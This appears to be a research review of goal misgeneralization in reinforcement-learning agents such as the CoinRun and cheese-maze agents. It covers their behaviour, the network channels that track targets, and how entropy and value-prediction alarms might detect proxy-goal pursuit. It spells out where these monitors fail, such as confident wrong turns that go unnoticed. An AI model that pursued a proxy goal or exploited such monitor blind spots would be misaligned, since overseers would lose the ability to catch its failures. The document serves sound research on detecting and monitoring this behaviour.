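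Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the environment to remove this problem. They used a five-by-five maze without dead ends, drew new objects that stayed visible after shrinking, and ended the episode when the agent reached either object. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. They measured skill by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took about 96.

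Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference between the two objects, but both groups kept their skill. The skill of the second group is some of the most useful evidence about paths, because wavering between the objects would have lengthened their episodes. These agents appear to have gone to one object fairly promptly, and to have chosen different objects on different levels.

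This test could miss brief wavering, though not prolonged wavering. In such a small maze, one step in the wrong direction and back adds two steps to a route of about four. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot episode length on a scale from 0 to 100, where a difference of two would be hard to see.

They also measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated a rate of 80 per cent as a full preference. By that standard, an agent that reaches the other object first in a fifth of episodes may have no attraction to it. The 20 per cent figure cannot be used to correct the original 89 per cent, because it applies only to the small maze, and the 89 per cent came from mazes of many sizes and already excluded some forced contacts.

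The result depended on the colour of the line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. They attribute this mainly to which colour channel each agent had learned to use to detect its target, since yellow appears in both the red and green channels. With a blue line, some agents lost skill. An agent's preference and its tendency to wander may therefore both depend on what its network can detect, and neither requires a conflict between goals.

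### Surplus keys and the inventory

The keys-and-chests agent takes the least direct paths of the three. Langosco and colleagues observed that on the test levels it goes out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it leaves chests unopened and spends the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen.

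The detours for surplus keys fit the proxy goal, so they do not necessarily involve any doubt. Training did little to discourage them, since opening a chest 30 steps late reduces its discounted value by only about 3 per cent.

The agent's pursuit of the keys shown in its inventory is harder to classify. Its persistence is consistent with a goal of collecting keys, but it has also failed to distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one it already holds. It had little practice at this in training. Chests were plentiful and it could soon use any key it picked up, so a well-stocked inventory would have been rare. If lack of practice explains the failure, the distraction should mostly begin after the agent has collected the last key in the maze, when the only keys left on the screen are those in the inventory. Langosco and colleagues do not report when it begins.

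The paper plots the average return, which is much lower on the many-keys levels than on the training levels. The low return could come from detours, time lost to the inventory or ordinary wandering, but there are no separate figures for each. Even the claim that the agent prefers keys to chests has no published rate comparable to the 89 per cent for the gem.

### Why getting stuck is not the same as hesitating

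An agent that stays in a corner for a long time can look undecided. If it has no memory and the picture does not change, however, a long delay points to the opposite. Suppose the agent is pushing against a wall and has a fixed probability q of making a move that takes it away. The chance that it is still there after n steps is

P(still stuck) = (1 − q)^n

If the chance q of leaving at each step is 0.1, an agent has about a 0.5 per cent chance of staying for 50 steps. If q is 0.01, that chance is about 61 per cent, and the choice between pushing and leaving has an entropy of only 0.06 nats. The most confident agents therefore stay stuck for longest, because an agent that gave leaving a higher probability would soon leave.

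Moving back and forth is no clearer a sign. Suppose an agent almost always moves from square A to square B, and from B back to A. It would look indecisive, but its entropy would be low at every step. This might happen if the cheese had the most influence on the network's output in one square and the corner had the most in the other. The path would then show a real conflict between goals that no entropy threshold could detect.

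Under the definitions in use, getting stuck usually counts as a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues classify it this way for CoinRun, as do Shah and colleagues for their sphere-visiting agent. This is reasonable when the agent makes no progress towards any goal, but less convincing when it alternates between approaching the cheese and approaching the corner, because each stretch of its path is skilful. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that averages can mislead, because an agent can reach the target in about 4 steps on most levels and get stuck on the rest. If the stuck episodes run to the 500-step limit, an average of 200 steps means that about 40 per cent of levels ended that way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this pattern, but the average alone could make such an agent look mildly hesitant on every level.

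### Testing whether a path has a purpose

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that compares a goal-directed account of behaviour with a "device" account. The definition can also be used to score a whole path. Their grid test of the definition had five steps.

1. They fixed a normal start and a normal goal, and drew a new random start and a new random goal for each path.
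2. They scripted four types of path. The training path takes a shortest route from a random start to the normal goal. The misgeneralized path does the same although the real goal has moved. The robust path takes a shortest route to the moved goal. The skill-failure path starts from a random square and makes random moves for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorized route from the normal start, it follows that route to the normal goal.
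3. For the goal-directed account, they treated every accessible square as a possible goal, along with the real goal, and gave all of them equal weight. For each goal they computed the probability of the path if the agent usually moved towards that goal but acted at random on a share ε of steps, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
4. For the device account, they considered rules that react only to the type of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). They gave all such rules equal weight and again allowed any share of random actions.
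5. They compared the two resulting probabilities.

Write A for the negative log-probability on the goal-directed account and D for the same quantity on the device account. Lower values mean a better explanation. If the two accounts are equally likely beforehand,

P(goal-directed | path) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

| Scripted path | A (goal-directed) | D (device) | Probability of goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
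| Training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralized | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Skill failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Long paths tend to have low probabilities on both accounts, so it is more useful to compare A and D within a row. The goal-directed account is better by 15.9 for the misgeneralized path, compared with 15.1 for the training path and 20 for the robust one. By this measure, the path to the wrong goal is as purposeful as the path to the right one. The device account is better only for the skill-failure path.

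Brief wavering affects the score, but an agent could waver and still count as goal-directed with near certainty. For a 20-step path to a known goal, with four possible moves and one best move at each square, averaging over ε gives a negative log-probability of about 2.8. If the path includes two steps in the wrong direction and two more to make up for them, the figure rises to about 10.7. That is a large increase for so little wavering, but it is only about half the margin by which the misgeneralized path passed the test.

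Langosco and colleagues scripted the misgeneralized path to take a shortest route, to imitate the behaviour they had seen in the maze, so it could not have shown hesitation. The experiment therefore shows that the test can tell purposeful movement from aimless movement, but not how directly a trained agent moves. Recorded paths from the maze agents would be a natural next test, because the largest mazes are 25 by 25 and so have about as many possible goals as the grid. No such analysis appears to have been published.

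### Measures that would show hesitation

Several simple measures could show hesitation in recorded paths, but each has innocent explanations too.

| Measure | How to compute it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Count the moves that undo the previous move | Retreat from an enemy; randomly drawn actions |
| Pauses | Count the steps on which the agent's position stays the same | Waiting for an enemy to pass; pushing against a wall |
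| Excess length | Subtract the length of the shortest route from the number of steps taken | Searching for an object missing from the image |
| Windowed action entropy | Compute the entropy of the actions taken over the last few steps | A winding corridor; a complicated series of jumps |

Pauses would be especially informative in the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that 11 of the 15 buttons do nothing there and that agents quickly learn to use only the other four. A trained agent that began pressing inactive buttons near the decision square would be breaking an established habit. In CoinRun, waiting can be good play, so pauses would have to be compared with those on similar terrain in training levels.

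Excess length is also easiest to interpret in the maze. Because the original mazes have no loops, every move takes the agent either one step closer to a given target or one step further away. If the target is d steps away at the start and the agent reaches it after L moves, then

moves away from the target = (L − d) / 2

Suppose the corner is 20 steps away and the agent arrives after 26, having made three moves away from the corner. A single three-step trip towards the cheese would involve one reversal, whereas three separate one-step detours would involve at least three, so counting reversals as well as excess length distinguishes one long detour from several short ones. An agent that goes straight to the corner has no excess length relative to the corner, however far its route takes it from the cheese, but measuring only against the cheese would make its confident mistake look like hesitation.

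### Failed searches in virtual homes

In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) applied one of these measures to a different navigation task. They trained agents with a memory to find a type of object, such as a chair, in virtual copies of real buildings within 500 steps. To quantify unstable behaviour, they computed the entropy of the agent's actions in each ten-step stretch of an episode and averaged the results over the episode.

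Across 300 test episodes, failures tended to have higher action entropy than successes. The difference was clearer for an agent whose final stage of training rewarded only finding the object than for one that also earned rewards for exploring, perhaps because the exploring agent wandered even when it succeeded.

This entropy is calculated from the actions an agent took, whereas the H(s) of a novelty trigger is calculated from the probabilities its network assigned in one state. Ten moves forward give an entropy of 0, and five left turns and five right turns give 0.69 nats, whether the agent alternates left and right in place or makes all five left turns first. Because the entropy doesn't depend on the order of the actions, it can't distinguish dithering from a deliberate change of direction.

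The failures in these homes also mostly differed in kind from those in CoinRun. Ye and colleagues labelled them by hand and found agents circling the same places, colliding repeatedly with debris or exploring steadily without finding the object. They turned most of these labels into approximate rules. For example, an episode counted as a collision failure if the agent hit obstacles more than 50 times before entering two new areas. Similar rules could separate the stuck episodes in CoinRun and the maze from the rest.

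One type of failure resembles goal misgeneralization. The agent sees the object, approaches it and then goes past it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward for exploring may cause this. They do not report action entropy separately for these episodes, so it is unknown whether the agent behaved as erratically in them as in the other failures. The overall result supports windowed entropy as a sign that an agent is struggling. But a CoinRun agent that keeps running and jumping to the right past the coin is not struggling in that sense, and its windowed entropy might look normal.

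Their measure of efficiency would also need adjusting. It scores a successful episode as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failed episode as zero. A maze agent that goes directly to the corner and one that wanders until time runs out would both score zero for missing the cheese. If the corner counted as the goal, the direct agent would score 1, and an agent that took 26 steps when the shortest route was 20 would score 0.77.

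### Newer maze experiments

More recent studies have concentrated on which goal an agent reaches. Brown and Young used eight-by-eight mazes and recorded which of two objects the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. This separates choices from failures to arrive, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that goes directly to an object from one that turns back several times before reaching the same object.

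Brown and Young's training also penalized delay much more heavily than the original experiments. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and reaching the goal earned 1, so ten wasted steps cancelled the whole reward. In the original maze, ten steps of delay reduce the reward's value by about 1 per cent. Even if Brown and Young's agents turned out to move without hesitation, the original agents might not, because they were trained with so little pressure to hurry.

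In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze with a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, and moved the cheese's usual position to the top-left corner. They base the best possible return on a shortest path to the cheese. Counting moves away from a target would still work in this layout, but there might be no single decision square at which to look for wavering, because several routes can be equally short.

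As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published counts of reversals or pauses, or measurements of excess path length or windowed action entropy, for misgeneralizing agents in CoinRun, the two original maze variants or keys-and-chests. All four measures need only a record of positions and actions, which researchers could collect by running the environments and training code that Langosco and colleagues released.

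## The maze agent between cheese and corner

The maze agent trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five region sometimes takes cheese placed elsewhere and sometimes goes to the corner, so it should be the most likely of the agents to waver between two goals.

### One fork per maze

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner can split only once. A maze therefore has at most one decision square, and it has none if the cheese is on the way to the corner.

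Because the maze has no loops, an agent that has entered the corner's branch can reach the cheese only by going back through the decision square. A supervisor who steps in ten moves too late therefore adds twenty moves to the journey.

### Which distances predict the choice

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 random mazes and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. It went to the corner instead in at most 28.6 per cent, since in some mazes it reached neither.

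They then used logistic regression to predict from the maze's layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. Guessing that it always would is right 71.4 per cent of the time. Of the 11 measurements they tried one at a time, six did better, all of them distances from the cheese to something else. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help on its own. Many of the six overlap heavily, so Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three distances whose coefficients never changed sign. Using these three together, the regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time.

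| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy if left out | Sign in 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% | Negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% | Negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

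A negative coefficient means that a greater distance makes the agent less likely to reach the cheese. The last column covers the networks trained with regions from 3-by-3 to 15-by-15, each tested on about 550 mazes. The agents trained with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 area.

The cheese's distance from the corner has the most effect on whether the agent goes for it. The agent is more likely to turn aside for cheese near where it was placed in training, even though every maze in the sample requires a detour to reach it. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese also clearly matters. When Mini and colleagues edited mazes by hand to lengthen this path while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to head for the cheese.

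The evidence that straight-line distance, the third distance, matters is weaker. The behavior of an agent that only maximized discounted reward would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on how close it looks on the screen, so an effect of straight-line distance would suggest that visual closeness attracts the agent. But the step count and the straight-line distance from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the team lost no accuracy by leaving the straight-line distance out.

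### Firm choices or split probabilities

As with the preferences of Brown and Young's agents, the agent could reach its 71.4 per cent success rate by choosing firmly in each maze or by choosing at random with the same odds in every maze. If it chose at random, the entropy of the outcome would be about 0.60 nats.

The regression rules out the purely random account, because if every maze had the same odds, no measurement of the layout could beat the 71.4 per cent baseline. It also limits how random the agent can be. If p_i is the chance that the agent reaches the cheese in maze i, then for any method of prediction

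expected accuracy ≤ average of max(p_i, 1 − p_i)

An accuracy of 82.4 per cent therefore implies that the more likely outcome in a maze happens, on average, at least about 82 per cent of the time, allowing for sampling error. The average entropy of the outcome is then at most about 0.47 nats. The remaining errors could come from random draws or from features of the maze that the regression left out. One run per maze is not enough to separate the two, but 100 runs per maze would be.

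### The probabilities at the fork

Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's action probabilities at the decision square in the first 100 mazes of the generator's sequence. They added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before plotting them, so duplicate buttons do not make the network look more indecisive. (They count seven buttons that do nothing in the maze, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek report 11.) The median probability of stepping towards the cheese was 0.81.

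In half the mazes, the agent's probability of taking the cheese was 0.81 or less. If the agent were nearly certain in every maze and took the cheese in about 70 per cent of them, the median would be close to 1. Together with the regression, this supports an account between the two extremes, in which the layout determines which way the agent leans but in many mazes leaves it well short of certain. The median alone is not enough to establish how many mazes are close to an even split.

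The agent's behaviour can be more decisive than its action probabilities. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.81, moves towards the corner with probability 0.09 and stands still with probability 0.10. After standing still, the agent sees the same image and draws again from the same probabilities, so it eventually heads for the cheese in 0.81/0.90, or 90 per cent, of runs. An observer would see a short pause in some runs and a direct route in the rest.

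The agent samples a new action at every step, so it can still change course after the decision square. Mini and colleagues report that it generally heads for the cheese when nearby and otherwise follows the route towards the corner. There are exceptions, such as a maze in which it went to the corner despite being only three squares from the cheese.

They illustrate this with maps that have an arrow on every square, pointing in the agent's net direction. These maps are poor evidence of how uncertain the agent is, because each arrow shows only the probability of right minus left and of up minus down. An agent that has a 50% chance each of moving up and down gets an arrow of length zero, and so does one that is certain to stand still. Computing the entropy would require the original five action probabilities.

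### Channels that track the cheese

The action probabilities suggest that the cheese influences the agent even when it lies outside the training region. To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze image. They moved the cheese, looked at how the grids changed, and found 11 channels with high values at or near the cheese's position.

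A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting the agent's behaviour, so the researchers tested the 11 channels by replacing their values with values from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's position, although the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry other information.

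A second version of the test measured the change in action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes. Here the effects were much smaller:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These averages were weaker than the team expected. One reason may be that most squares are corridors where both goals require the same move, so the cheese's position hardly matters there. Averages over a whole maze can therefore hide a large effect at the one square where the agent has to choose.

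The channels can also redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5 at a chosen position, where real cheese produces a value of about 0.6. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves along the direct route to a target:

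P_path = [π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1))]^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all possible targets was 0.647 when researchers changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the corner were harder to reach by any of these methods, which fits the finding that the agent tends to ignore cheese far from the corner.

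The same formula could score how directly the agent commits to a route, but it would detect brief hesitation poorly. If the agent chooses each move on a 20-step route with probability 0.95, the score is 0.95. If one of those moves is instead an even choice between two branches, the score falls only to 0.92.

### Removing the cheese from the network's view

Mini and colleagues did something close to erasing the cheese inside the maze network and checking whether the action probabilities changed. With the mouse at the start of a maze, they recorded the layer's 32,768 values once with the cheese and once without it. The difference is the "cheese vector", which they subtracted at every later step.

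Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and raised the probability of stepping towards the corner to nearly 1. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect does not come from disturbing the network in general. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had almost exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few it did not. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. This suggests that the subtraction mostly hides cheese at one location rather than reducing a general attraction to it. That would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese.

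The result gives a rough estimate of how much uncertainty the cheese causes. If only two actions had any probability, a split of 0.81 and 0.19 would have an entropy of 0.49 nats, compared with 0.13 nats for a split of 0.03 and 0.97. So at the median, the cheese makes the agent less certain at the decision square than it would be if it were simply heading for the corner. This fits the predicted peak in entropy for an agent trained with an intermediate region. But the comparison is indirect, because Mini and colleagues published probabilities, not entropies, and gave no equivalent figures for the squares just before and after the fork or for training mazes.

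In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner, a member of the team, repeated the subtraction on Langosco and colleagues' other maze networks. It worked in every network that ever detoured for the cheese, though one detoured too rarely for a clear result. The agent trained with the cheese always in the corner never detoured for it, so the subtraction had nothing to remove. Its behavior matches the lost-information argument's prediction, unlike that of the agent trained with the five-by-five region.

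### Strengthening the pull of the corner

Turner also looked for a vector that would attract the agent to the corner. He edited a maze so that its highest reachable square on the right-hand side was closer to the top-right corner of the image, then subtracted the layer's values in the original maze from those in the edited one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and a vector from one maze often worked in others. It also corrected some runs in which the unmodified agent had stopped well short of the corner, so "going to the corner" only approximately describes the proxy goal.

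When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both effects appeared, which suggests that attraction to the cheese and attraction to the corner are at least partly separate influences on the agent's actions. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner had no explanation for this. Researchers can therefore remove most of the cheese's influence, but they have no equally simple way to remove the corner's.

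### Tracing the wrong turn to particular channels

Information about the cheese enters the agent's decision through the 11 cheese-tracking channels, but this doesn't explain why the agent sometimes turns the wrong way. A participant in an AI safety training programme later looked for the reason closer to the output, in the network's last convolutional layer. The participant compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. In mazes like those in training, a total activation above 30 in this channel meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up.

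When the cheese was outside the training region, a total above 30 no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was, but the mouse still acted on it. In 25-by-25 mazes with the mouse at the decision square and the total above 30, the mouse's most probable move was up about 95 per cent of the time, usually away from the cheese. Channel 73 plays the same role for moves to the right. When its total was high in unfamiliar mazes, the most probable move was right in 98 per cent of cases, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33 per cent.

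The researcher tested whether channel 121 causes wrong turns by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner, where a signal to go up is seldom useful. The share of runs that reached the cheese rose from 40 to 52 per cent, so the channel contributes to the failure but isn't the only cause. Several other channels in the layer also appear to favour particular directions. The experiment doesn't explain why these channels respond to the route to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

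These percentages describe the most probable move, so they don't show how confident the agent was. But the mechanism suggests how a wrong turn could come with high confidence. The final layers receive a strong "go up" signal like those that led to cheese in training, and they respond as usual. A detector that measured only the strength of that signal would find nothing unusual, even though an earlier layer represents the cheese in an unusual place.

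### Registering the cheese and acting on it

When Mini and colleagues first published their results, a reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation must consist of simpler computations like this one. Another team member added that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions. The distinction matters for detecting doubt because a network can encode the cheese's position accurately and still give it little weight. That seems to happen when the cheese is far from the corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in channel values from a maze with distant cheese, the mouse ignored the position those values indicated.

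In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a very different system, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, and tried to separate what it registers from what it does. They had it move to a goal square in a text version of MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Its action entropy rose as the grids became larger and more obstructed. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified 69 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, depending on grid size. Many moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best available moves on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the right goal with a faulty picture of the grid, though some of these cases could reflect errors by the probe.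 The model also tended to move towards a key that opened nothing, so a faulty picture can't account for every departure from the best route. The maze agent's wrong turns look more like the attraction to the key, because its network does register the cheese.

Other agents' targets may be harder to read from their networks. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, examined an agent that collects several kinds of object and found no channels specialized for particular kinds. Instead, strongly negative activations marked regions of interest and became more positive as the agent collected the objects there. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into simpler components, showed the same pattern. A monitor that relied on a dedicated "cheese channel" would not transfer directly to such an agent.

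### Consequences for an alarm

The maze network represents misplaced cheese, and the cheese affects its actions, so a novelty trigger has something to detect. The signal may also come early enough to be useful, because the agent sees the whole maze from its starting square. A monitor of the cheese-tracking channels could therefore detect cheese outside the training region before the agent moves.

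An alarm for misplaced cheese would, however, interrupt many successful runs. All 5,239 mazes in the behavioural study had the cheese outside the training region, so a perfect alarm would have gone off in every one. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and those interruptions would have been unnecessary. Mazes with the cheese on the way to the corner would have added to them.

An entropy alarm has a different weakness because entropy is the same whether the agent leans towards the right goal or the wrong one. The table gives a simplified example with two possible moves at the decision square and an alarm set at 0.4 nats.

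| Probability of the step to the cheese | Entropy (nats) | Alarm? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.13 | No | Agent takes the cheese undisturbed |
| 0.81 | 0.49 | Yes | False alarm |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | Yes | Useful about half the time |
| 0.19 | 0.49 | Yes | Useful alarm |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | No | Agent goes to the corner unnoticed |

In the behavioural statistics, the farther the cheese is from the corner, the less likely the agent is to pursue it. In the mazes least like training, its probability of stepping towards the cheese may therefore be close to zero. Entropy would then be highest at intermediate distances and low again at the greatest ones, where failures would probably go unnoticed.

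The alarm would also have to respond to a single frame. If the cheese raised the entropy by 0.36 nats at the decision square and nowhere else on a 40-step route, the average over the route would rise by only 0.009 nats. A threshold on individual frames could detect the peak, but it would have to be high enough that ordinary forks on familiar mazes didn't trigger the alarm. Anyone could measure the agent's entropy at those forks, which is needed to set the threshold, by running the released networks on training mazes.

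## What the critic's value estimates show

An entropy alarm is computed from the actor's output. The critic's value estimate could also provide a warning, and it has been measured directly in CoinRun. The measurements suggest that the critic also fails when the coin moves, though in a different way from the actor.

### Value with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

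On training levels, the critic's value estimate should rise somewhat as the agent nears the end. If an agent at the start of a level has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a coin 100 steps away, its expected discounted reward is 10 × 0.9 × 0.905, or about 8.1, and this figure approaches 10 as the agent nears the coin. But the estimate also stays high at an end wall with no coin beside it, which is wrong because the agent will keep pushing right there and earn nothing. An accurate estimate would be close to 0.

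This is what the lost-information argument predicts, though the critic's own weights could also be ignoring a coin that the shared features represent.

The comparison is also between group averages. Suppose each group had 150 images and values within a group had a standard deviation of 1.5, on a scale where the coin is worth 10. The difference between the two averages would then be uncertain by about ±0.34. The comparison could miss a coin that raised the value by a few tenths, or one that raised it in some frames and lowered it in others. However, an average effect that small would be little use to an alarm, because values would vary much more between ordinary frames.

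### Which parts of the image matter

To find out what the critic responds to, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps. For each pixel, they calculated the gradient of the value estimate, which is how fast the estimate changes with the pixel's brightness. They averaged this over the colour channels, divided by the largest result in the image and blurred the map. The end wall had a large attribution on both training and test levels. The coin, enemies and saws occasionally had large attributions too, but the wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

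The signs of these attributions were hard to interpret. A saw sometimes had a positive attribution, as if it made success more likely. Langosco and colleagues therefore used only the attributions' absolute values, which don't distinguish objects that raise the value estimate from objects that lower it. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

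Gradients can also miss an important object entirely. Suppose the value estimate rises with the strength of a feature until the strength reaches 1, then stays flat. At a strength of 3 the gradient is 0, although removing the feature would lower the estimate. *Understanding RL Vision* avoided this problem by using integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as a hidden layer's activations grow from zero to their actual levels, so the contributions sum to the total change in the value estimate.

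With this method, coins usually made a positive contribution and enemies a negative one, but some contributions had the wrong sign. The article tentatively attributes these errors to correlation between objects. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, training doesn't determine how to divide the rise between them. The first two rows of the table are the article's example, and the third is a further possibility.

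| Weight on coin | Weight on wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics would give the same value estimate at the end of a training level. Their estimates would differ only when the coin and the wall appear separately, and Langosco and colleagues' critic behaves most like the third.

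### A critic that did respond to coins

The model in *Understanding RL Vision* had a feature that responded strongly to coins. In one frame, the model mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. The shape was next to a wall, as a real coin would have been.

That response may depend on the coin's usual surroundings. The character is always in the centre of this model's images, so a coin that the agent has already run past is in the left half, where the network never encountered coins during ordinary play.

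The misplaced-coin study also tested this published model on levels with randomly placed coins. The model ran past those coins too, and they mostly lost their positive attribution. But the model had trained on the original release of CoinRun and the test levels came from Procgen's version, so more than the coin's position had changed.

*Understanding RL Vision* also tested whether features found by attribution affect behaviour. Editing the network's weights to remove the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent. Making saws invisible to the unedited network raised the share to 32.20 per cent, so the network had other ways of detecting them. The paper reports the same test for enemies moving left but not for coins, so we don't know how much the coin feature guided that agent.

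### Through the end wall

On ordinary levels, an agent that moves right behaves the same as one that seeks the end wall. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall to distinguish the two. If the actor pursued the states that the critic values most, the agent would stop at the wall or return to it after passing through.

The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and continued right. If those trials were independent, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 per cent. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, then fell as the agent kept moving right.

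Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor's proxy goal is to move right and the critic's is to reach the wall. The critic doesn't choose actions, so "goal" applies to it more loosely. Its proxy is a cue it uses to predict reward. The area beyond the wall is unfamiliar, and the value estimate may fall there simply because the wall is no longer ahead, rather than because the network has registered a missed reward.

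### How actor and critic can differ

In this architecture, the actor and critic share everything up to a final list of features h. Each then has its own linear layer:

V = w · h + b

z_a = w_a · h + b_a

Here z_a is the score for action a before softmax. A feature can have a large weight in w but little effect on which action scores highest.

Training gives the actor and critic different tasks. The critic has to distinguish frames where reward is close and safe from frames where it is distant or at risk, and the end wall is a large, reliable cue for that. The actor only has to rank the actions in each frame, and it can do this without using the wall because moving right is usually best whether or not the wall is in view. The two proxies never conflict on training levels because moving right leads to the wall. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it in the network's weights.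 Langosco and colleagues say only that the actor and critic have different inductive biases.

PPO doesn't correct the mismatch. The critic's value estimates help train the actor but aren't used to choose actions after training. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values. Such a critic would be useful for monitoring the agent.

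### An alarm based on prediction error

A supervisor could compare each forecast with what happens next. Taking the first reward out of the discounted sum that the value estimate approximates gives

V(s_t) ≈ E[ r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) ]

The one-step prediction error is the difference between the two sides for the step that actually occurred:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

For an accurate critic, these errors average zero. A large negative error means that the agent's prospects suddenly look worse than forecast.

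Suppose the critic's output is 8 as the agent reaches a permeable wall, no reward arrives, and the next output is 5. Then

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 5 − 8 = −3.005

or about −3.0. On a training level, the agent would have touched the coin instead. The reward would be 10, the episode would end with no further value, and the error would be 10 − 8 = +2. An alarm set at −2 would separate these two cases.

A large negative error would come too late to save the coin. Suppose the agent passed the coin at step 15, when the value estimate was 5, and reached the wall at step 35. Since the critic doesn't respond to the coin, passing it leaves the estimate at about 5, and the error is 0.999 × 5 − 5 = −0.005. If the estimate then rises steadily to 8, the errors over the next 20 steps average about +0.14, as if the agent were doing better than expected. The first large negative error comes at the wall, 20 steps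 after the agent passed the coin. Requests for help that come only at the far wall are also too late.

With an ordinary solid wall, the alarm might not go off even then. If the agent keeps pushing against the wall and the estimate stays at 8, each error is 0.999 × 8 − 8 = −0.008. Adding up the discounted errors over n steps gives

total error = −8 × (1 − 0.999^n)

This is only −0.76 after 100 steps, and it takes about 470 steps to reach −3. When time runs out, the final error is −8 if the supervisor assigns the ending a value of zero, but by then the episode is over. A better rule for a solid wall would be a timer that goes off when the value has stayed high without a reward for longer than it ever did in training. It would keep the agent from spending hundreds of steps at the wall, though it still wouldn't detect the moment when the agent passed the coin.

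### What the alarm needs

The formula includes the reward, which a supervisor may not be able to observe in deployment. This is easy to work around in CoinRun because touching the coin ends the episode, so any step that doesn't end the episode must have had a reward of 0. The same is true of the cheese in the maze.

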